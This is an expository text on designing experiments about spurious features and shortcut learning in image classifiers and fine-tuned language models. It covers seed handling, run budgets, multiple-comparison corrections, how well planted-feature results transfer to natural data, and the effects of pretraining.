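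Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that repeating a training run with different seeds answers neither of two common questions: which method can produce the best model, and which family of models is better overall. For the first, Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other setting and comparing the best model from each method. For the second, varying only the seed samples a small and biased part of the family, which includes models with all possible settings. Of 85 language-processing papers Bethard reviewed, 24 used a single fixed seed and another 24 compared methods by varying only the seed.

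Tuning the random seed makes sense only if seeds that do well on one test set also do well on new data. Jordan's results suggest that they often don't for fully trained image classifiers, though they can when training is unstable. In one experiment with the language model BERT-Large, the differences between runs largely reflected real differences in how well the models would do on new data.

A training-only experiment is usually meant to measure how well a method does on average when a stated rule selects its settings. Bethard's objection still applies in part, because the selected settings may partly reflect luck. Ideally, the experimenter would repeat all of the tuning for every run. Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 such repetitions took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for tuning once and training 100 times.

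The cheaper approach has a limit. All the runs share the same tuned settings, so their errors are correlated. If each result has variance V and any two have correlation ρ, the average of n results has variance

V[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

If the correlation between runs, ρ, is 0.1, averaging any number of them is no more precise than averaging ten independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying only the initial weights was at best as precise as two full repetitions. Varying every other random choice as well was as precise as 2 to 100 full repetitions, depending on the task, and took no extra computation. Final runs should therefore vary the data order, the marked examples and the features, as well as the initial weights.

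### A budget in two stages

Comparing two methods at five values of k and five learning rates, with 20 seeds per combination, takes 1,000 runs. Most of those runs would go to learning rates that the experimenter then discards. A two-stage plan uses fewer runs to choose the rate.

| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep with 3 seeds | 2 methods × 5 values of k × 5 rates × 3 seeds | 150 |
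| Final comparison with 20 fresh seeds | 2 methods × 5 values of k × 1 rate × 20 seeds | 200 |
| Total | | 350 |

With a spread of 5 points, the final comparison can detect differences of about 4.4 points at each k. The sweep is much less precise. If one rate is truly 5 points better than another, averages over three runs will rank them correctly about 89 percent of the time. When two rates are nearly tied, the experimenter can take both to the second stage, which takes 20 more runs each time.

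The second stage must use new seeds because the winning rate was probably lucky in the sweep. Suppose all five rates are equally good and the spread is 5 points. The best of the five three-run averages will be about 3.4 points too high on average. If the other method has a spread of only 1 point, its best will be about 0.7 points too high. Comparing the sweep results would then favour the more variable method by 2.7 points, even if the two were equally good. Adding 17 new runs to the first method's three lucky ones would still leave a bias of about 0.5 points.

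Fresh runs are needed even if the models from the sweep are tested on new images. A network that happened to rely less on the added feature would also do better on new conflicting images, so its score would still overestimate the method's average. Reveron-Fonseca tuned learning rates on three seeds and excluded those seeds from every later evaluation. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) likewise uses separate seeds for development and confirmation. It also notes that reusing seed numbers in different conditions does not make those conditions independent replications.

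Adding a control training set for each of the four nonzero values of k raises the two-stage total to 630 runs, compared with 1,800 when using 20 seeds throughout.

### Handling many comparisons

Comparing two methods at five values of k gives five chances of a false alarm. If the methods are equal and the five tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 23 percent. With three test sets there are 15 comparisons, and the chance rises to 54 percent. Tests that share models or seeds are not independent, but running more of them still makes a false alarm more likely.

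The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison before the final runs, such as accuracy on the conflicting test set at k = 16, and to treat the others as exploratory. If several comparisons matter equally, the experimenter can use Holm's correction, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01. When the spread is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference at that level takes 24 runs per method instead of 16.

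The experimenter should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter. In the follow-up experiment, Reveron-Fonseca had required a 15-point advantage before attributing the gap to memory. The measured advantage of 3.3 points was statistically significant even after Holm's correction, but it fell far short of that threshold.

A nonsignificant difference does not show that two methods are equal. To support a claim that they are, the experimenter has to choose a margin and show that the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within it. If the methods really are equal, the formula from Knopov and Shvai gives about 17s²/margin² runs per method for an 80 percent chance of showing this. With a spread (s) of 5 points, this is 18 runs for a margin of 5 points and 108 for a margin of 2. The same applies to a claim that added features cause no accuracy drop, which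 compares models trained with and without those features.

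## Do results from planted features carry over to natural data and language models?

Some results carry over. Experiments with planted features can show that a method is able to depend on a misleading cue, and ordinary networks do depend on such cues in natural data. The size of an accuracy drop and the ranking of methods carry over less reliably, because natural features are rarely as uniform as a mark in the corner of an image.

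The main argument for planting a feature is that the experimenter knows which examples contain it and can change its strength, its frequency and its link with the label while leaving everything else alone. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* names this precise control as the key advantage of artificial data. With natural photographs, an experimenter who wants cows without grass has to choose different photographs, which also differ in many other ways.

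Results from planted features may not carry over because planted marks are unnaturally clean. They look the same in every image and often match the label every time, and a linear classifier could predict the label from most of the marks in the unlearnable datasets. A method that removes such marks may not help against a varied background. *Spawrious* (2023) therefore asks for test problems with photorealistic images, detailed backgrounds and several levels of difficulty. It warns that cartoons and artificially corrupted images are poorly suited to current architectures, which can distort a comparison of methods.

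### Bird feeders and graffiti in ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet for features that are enough to trigger a class when its object is absent. For each class, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, and record how much each unit in its next-to-last layer adds to the class's score for each training image of that class.
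2. Use principal component analysis to find the combinations of units along which these images vary most.
3. For each of the top 128 combinations, start from a grey image and change it until the combination responds strongly. Keep the ten resulting pictures that the network assigns to the class with the most confidence.
4. Show a person these pictures, each with the five training images that activate the same combination most. The person marks a combination as spurious if the images consistently show, and the network mainly responds to, something other than the object.

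The last step took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. The count is incomplete because the search could find only features that this one network had learned.

Neuhaus and colleagues then searched 9 million other photographs for images with the feature but without the object. The network labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala", and three ordinary networks made the same mistakes. The researchers built a test set from such images, with 75 for each of 100 of the features. They included only images that at least two of the four networks had misclassified, so the test set shows that these errors occur but doesn't measure how common they are among all photographs of bird feeders, for example.

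About 15 percent of the hummingbird training images showed a feeder and another 15 percent showed part of one, which left plenty of images from which the networks could learn the bird itself. Similarly, when experimenters planted a pattern in part of a class, the networks could learn the class from the remaining images. In both cases, ordinary test accuracy did not reveal that the networks relied on the feeder or the pattern.

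The feeder differs from a planted pattern in other ways. Feeders vary in shape, and some have parts that imitate flowers, while real flowers also appear in photographs of bees. The networks labelled some bees on feeders "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Two classes can also share a natural feature that is more common in one of them. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the networks mistook many fountains for fireboats. An experimenter who gives each class its own mark will not see this kind of error.

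### Do the best methods stay the best?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared how 22 training methods ranked on different datasets. The best method on Waterbirds, whose birds are pasted onto backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, which contains photographs in natural contexts. Across methods, accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

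They argue that three things determine how a dataset behaves: how often the spurious feature goes with the label, how hard that feature is to learn, and how hard the core task is. To combine the three, they train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on examples from small groups. They then calculate

K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)]

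on the test group with the lowest accuracy. A high K means that the spurious feature is a large part of what makes the task difficult. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++.

Bell and colleagues suggest that developers calculate K for their own data and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. On six of eight datasets, this method had higher worst-group accuracy than the one with the best average over all benchmarks. The gain was small on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, where accuracy was 59.25 percent instead of 58.65. The rule failed on MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Its closest benchmark was Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature is a planted colour. The best method on Colored MNIST scored 72.3 percent on MetaShift, compared with 75.9 percent for the method with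 the best overall average.

An experiment with a planted feature is a better guide to results on natural data when the planted feature is about as hard to learn, and as closely tied to the label, as the natural one. Even then, the two rankings may differ.

### Words that matter and words that don't

Text has natural spurious features too. In SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the name "Spielberg" appears mostly in positive sentences (*Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, 2024), so a model can learn to treat the name as praise.

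*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts such names with negation words. Replacing a director's name does not change a review's sentiment. The word "not" can also mislead a model that treats every occurrence as a sign of a negative review, but a reader needs the word to understand the sentence. Balancing the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label works for names. It did not make models' performance independent of negation words, and deleting information about those words from a model's internal representation significantly harmed performance.

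A model loses nothing by ignoring a coloured patch or a random string, just as it loses nothing by ignoring the director's name. Success against planted marks is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a feature that the model needs in some sentences but that could mislead it in others.

### Opinions and gender as graded shortcuts

To teach a large language model a task, developers usually start with a *base model* pretrained on a lot of text, rather than with random weights. They then *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on data with spurious features of adjustable strength.

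In the first task, the model classified solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. Each example ended with a planted statement that the writer thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect, or was unsure. The training set had 1,750 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In the second task, the model classified people as attorneys or paralegals from their biographies, and the spurious feature was gender. The training set had 1,000 biographies from each profession.

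The strength p is the share of incorrect solutions that come with the opinion "incorrect", and 1 − p is the share of correct solutions that do. The rest are split equally between the other two opinions. At p = 0.5, the opinion is unrelated to the label. At p = 0.95, "unsure" appears with 47.5 percent of correct solutions and 2.5 percent of incorrect ones, so even a neutral opinion is a strong cue to the label. In the biographies, p is the share of attorneys who are men, and 1 − p is the share of paralegals who are men.

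The real data contained too few male paralegals for this (173, compared with 973 women), so Matton and colleagues had a language model rewrite some biographies to change the gender. They used the same number of rewritten biographies in both professions to keep traces of the rewriting from becoming a second spurious feature.

The link was reversed in the main test set. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random example of one class a higher score for that class than a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

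The underlying problems and biographies stayed the same at every p, but the assignment of opinions and genders did not, because each test set reversed the link at its own p. This matters for reading the results. Consider a model that looks only at whether the opinion is "incorrect". It ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one with probability (1 − p)² and has a tie, which counts half, with probability 2p(1 − p). Its AUROC is therefore

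(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

One such model would score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 on the test sets for p = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, without any change in training. The results fit the training-only design if each comparison stays within one test set. The table compares them this way, using models fine-tuned on balanced data as the baseline. "Whole text" means that fine-tuning trained the model to predict the words of the problem or biography as well as the answer, and "answer only" means that it trained the model to predict just the answer.

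| Task and training | Test for p = 0.75: balanced training | Test for p = 0.75: trained at 0.75 | Test for p = 0.95: balanced training | Test for p = 0.95: trained at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, whole text | 0.694 | 0.380 | 0.688 | 0.062 |
| Mathematics, answer only | 0.790 | 0.585 | 0.791 | 0.077 |
| Occupation, whole text | 0.942 | 0.878 | 0.938 | 0.271 |
| Occupation, answer only | 0.947 | 0.837 | 0.945 | 0.378 |

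At p = 0.95, the mathematics scores were close to 0.05, the score of a model that follows only the opinion. At p = 0.75, gender lowered the scores much less than the opinions did, probably because it is easier to recognise a profession from a biography than an error in a solution. At p = 0.95, the drops were similar, at 0.57 to 0.67 for gender and 0.63 to 0.71 for the opinions.

Each figure is an average over six models, but Matton and colleagues trained each model with a single seed and a single learning rate. The drops at p = 0.95 are too large and consistent to be due to chance. The smaller gaps, such as 0.878 versus 0.837 for the two kinds of training, are less certain.

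The paper is mainly about a way to reduce the dependence without retraining. The method changes the opinion or gender in each test example, runs the model on every version and averages the predictions. On the mathematics test for p = 0.95, this raised AUROC from 0.062 to 0.725 after training on the whole text and from 0.077 to 0.676 after training on the answer only.

### Learning from examples and from preferences

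These models learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Two other common methods train models on judgements of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad.

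Researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on artificial tasks in mathematical reasoning, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about documents. They set the degree of spurious correlation in the training data to 10 or 90 percent, and tested two kinds of flaw in that data: ambiguous features and too narrow a range of examples. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90 percent. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better in complex tasks with a lot of context. Comparing 10 and 90 percent isolates the effect of the training data only where both conditions use the same test questions.

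### Contests between text features

Another way to compare planted and natural features is to make them compete. A 2026 experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on data where two features always agreed, then tested it on data where they always disagreed. For example, the model learned to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose, then was tested on Spanish prose and English passages containing code. Its answers showed whether it had learned to classify by language or by the presence of code.

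The experimenter used 37 features, each with two values. Nine were mechanical marks, such as a random string, a fixed opening sentence or text in capitals. The others were properties of ordinary writing, including hedging, emotional tone, false claims and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake). Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 could be combined in all four ways. The values in each of these pairs can be matched in two ways, and training on both gave 1,326 contests.

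A language model wrote most of the passages, and a second one checked that they had the intended features. Both classes covered the same topics, so the topic did not predict the label. The experimenter matched the lengths of the test passages but not of the training passages.

The result of a contest between features A and B is d(A, B), the average log-odds with which the classifier follows A instead of B on the two kinds of test passage. The experimenter gave every feature a single strength s, chosen so that

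d(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

held as closely as possible across all pairs. Chess ratings work in a similar way. When the experimenter left one pair out and calculated the strengths from the others, they predicted the winner of the missing pair 92.4 percent of the time for fine-tuned models. For *probes*, linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of the unchanged model, the figure was 96.5 percent.

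There is a simple reason why this works for probes. Let feature A shift a passage's average activations by u in one direction or the other, and let B shift them by v. The two training classes then have the averages m + u + v and m − u − v, where m is the overall average. A basic probe measures position along the line between them, u + v. For a test passage where the features conflict, at m + u − v, its score relative to the midpoint is

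(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

The feature with the larger shift determines the prediction, whatever the angle between u and v. In the earlier linear example, predictions on reversed data likewise failed once the added features' total signal, ka², exceeded the core feature's signal of 1.

Activations were less useful for predicting the results of fine-tuning. Many mechanical marks influenced fine-tuned models much more than their effect on the activations suggested, so an experimenter who plants such a mark may overestimate how easily a model learns natural cues. But whether a feature is mechanical or natural does not always predict its strength. Language was among the strongest features, along with *leetspeak*, which replaces letters with digits. False claims, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest.

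Making the losing feature more pronounced, for example by making every sentence of a passage false, moved fine-tuned models towards it by an average of 3.7 log-odds units, which multiplies the odds by about 40. This changed the winner mostly in close contests, since many others had margins of 10 to 30 units. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also helped fine-tuned models but hardly affected probes.

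Assigning each feature a single strength cannot explain every result, because the feature a model follows can depend on how the features are paired. When the model learned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it followed mood, but when it learned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it followed confidence. Reversing the pairing also changed which feature the model followed when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with remarks in parentheses. This happened almost only with fine-tuning, and the experimenter found no rule that predicts when it will. It is therefore worth linking a planted feature to each label in turn.

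Fine-tuning was also unstable when features were closely matched. About 40 percent of these runs ended with a model that gave the same label to almost every passage. In others, the model followed a different feature when retrained on the same data.

These contests resemble the training-only design, but each pair has its own test passages, so there is no common test set on which to calculate an accuracy drop. Some of the extra experiments are closer to that design. In one, the experimenter added training examples in which the features conflicted and the label followed the weaker one. The experimenter found that the number of these counterexamples mattered, rather than their share of the training set.

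AI systems carried out most of the work, without a detailed review of their code. The experimenter thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, and estimated about an 80 percent chance that the overall account was right. The main worry was how the passages had been generated. This matters especially for natural data, because a passage written on request may show its features more plainly than ordinary text does. Four other models gave a similar ranking, which supports the results. The rank correlations were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

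### What the base model already knows

In a fine-tuning experiment, the base model is part of the learning method because it supplies the initial weights. A spurious feature that is absent from the fine-tuning data may still have appeared in the pretraining data.

In the experiment by Matton and colleagues, the models already relied on the opinions before any fine-tuning. The six models had an average AUROC of 0.948 when the opinions were linked to the labels as in the p = 0.95 training data, and 0.113 when the link was reversed. Fine-tuning at p = 0.95 lowered the second figure only slightly, to between 0.06 and 0.08. The large gap between balanced and biased training therefore came mostly from balanced data removing the existing reliance. For gender, by contrast, the untuned models scored 0.814 and 0.762, and most of the dependence appeared during biased fine-tuning.

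An accuracy drop alone can't distinguish these two cases. The experimenter should also score the base model before fine-tuning, if it can already do the task. Planting a feature with no prior meaning, such as an invented word, would show more clearly what the model learns from fine-tuning.

How readily a model can use a feature also depends on pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) planted features that differ in how easily models can detect them. Some were simple prefixes, such as a dollar sign. Another, which the models could hardly detect, was whether the number of spaces near the start of the text was even. Both kinds can predict a label equally well, but according to the paper, training favours the feature that is easier to extract.

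A fine-tuned model can still rely on spurious features from pretraining while also learning new ones. *LEVI* (2024) shows this with a linear model. If a feature x₁ is zero in all the fine-tuning data, the gradient for its weight w₁ is also zero, because it is proportional to x₁, so w₁ keeps its pretrained value. If the fine-tuning data contain a different spurious feature, the finished model depends on both. In every training condition, including k = 0, the model can then make errors on a clean test set that contains x₁.

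Useful abilities can survive fine-tuning in the same way. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) pretrained small models to count symbols, then fine-tuned them on data with a spurious cue.

In the paper, a linear probe could still recover the count from the fine-tuned models' internal activations. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the counting task again. Low accuracy after such fine-tuning can therefore mean that the model can still detect the core feature but no longer uses it.

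Broader pretraining can reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. Bird feeders and eucalyptus are separate classes in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, so pretraining on it rewards a model for telling them apart from hummingbirds and koalas. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how well networks separated images with only the spurious feature from real images of the class, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pretraining on the larger set raised the score from 0.803 to 0.910 for one architecture and from 0.850 to 0.917 for another. The networks still relied strongly on spurious features for some classes, such as flagpoles.

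### One base model is one draw

Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds shows how much the result varies for one base model, but not what would have happened with another base model pretrained in the same way from a different seed.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) tested the effect of the pretraining seed using several copies of the language model BERT that differed only in that seed. It trained five models from each copy to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely their answers followed gender stereotypes about occupations. The copies' average scores had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If the pretraining seed had made no difference, the standard deviation of these five-run averages would have been only about 0.05.

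*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found an even clearer effect. Across 266 pretraining seeds, the choice of seed explained the vast majority of the variance in how well fine-tuned models generalised. The variation remained among checkpoints with nearly the same pretraining loss, so two base models can look equally good before fine-tuning and still generalise differently afterwards.

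The paper also pretrained all 90 combinations of one seed's initial weights with another's data order, using ten seeds. A seed's original result did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). A good result seems to come from a particular combination of initial weights and data order, although each combination was pretrained only once.

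As with the draws of planted features in the previous section, more runs on one base model therefore cannot replace trying others. Starting two methods from the same base model removes some of its influence from the comparison, but not the part that favours one method over the other.

Pretraining many large models is too expensive for most experimenters. They can instead use small models that have already been pretrained several times, or repeat the comparison on models from different developers, as Matton and colleagues did with three families. Model families also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so a result that holds across them is good evidence of a general effect, but if the results differ, the cause is hard to identify. Experimenters who use only one base model should name it in their conclusion.
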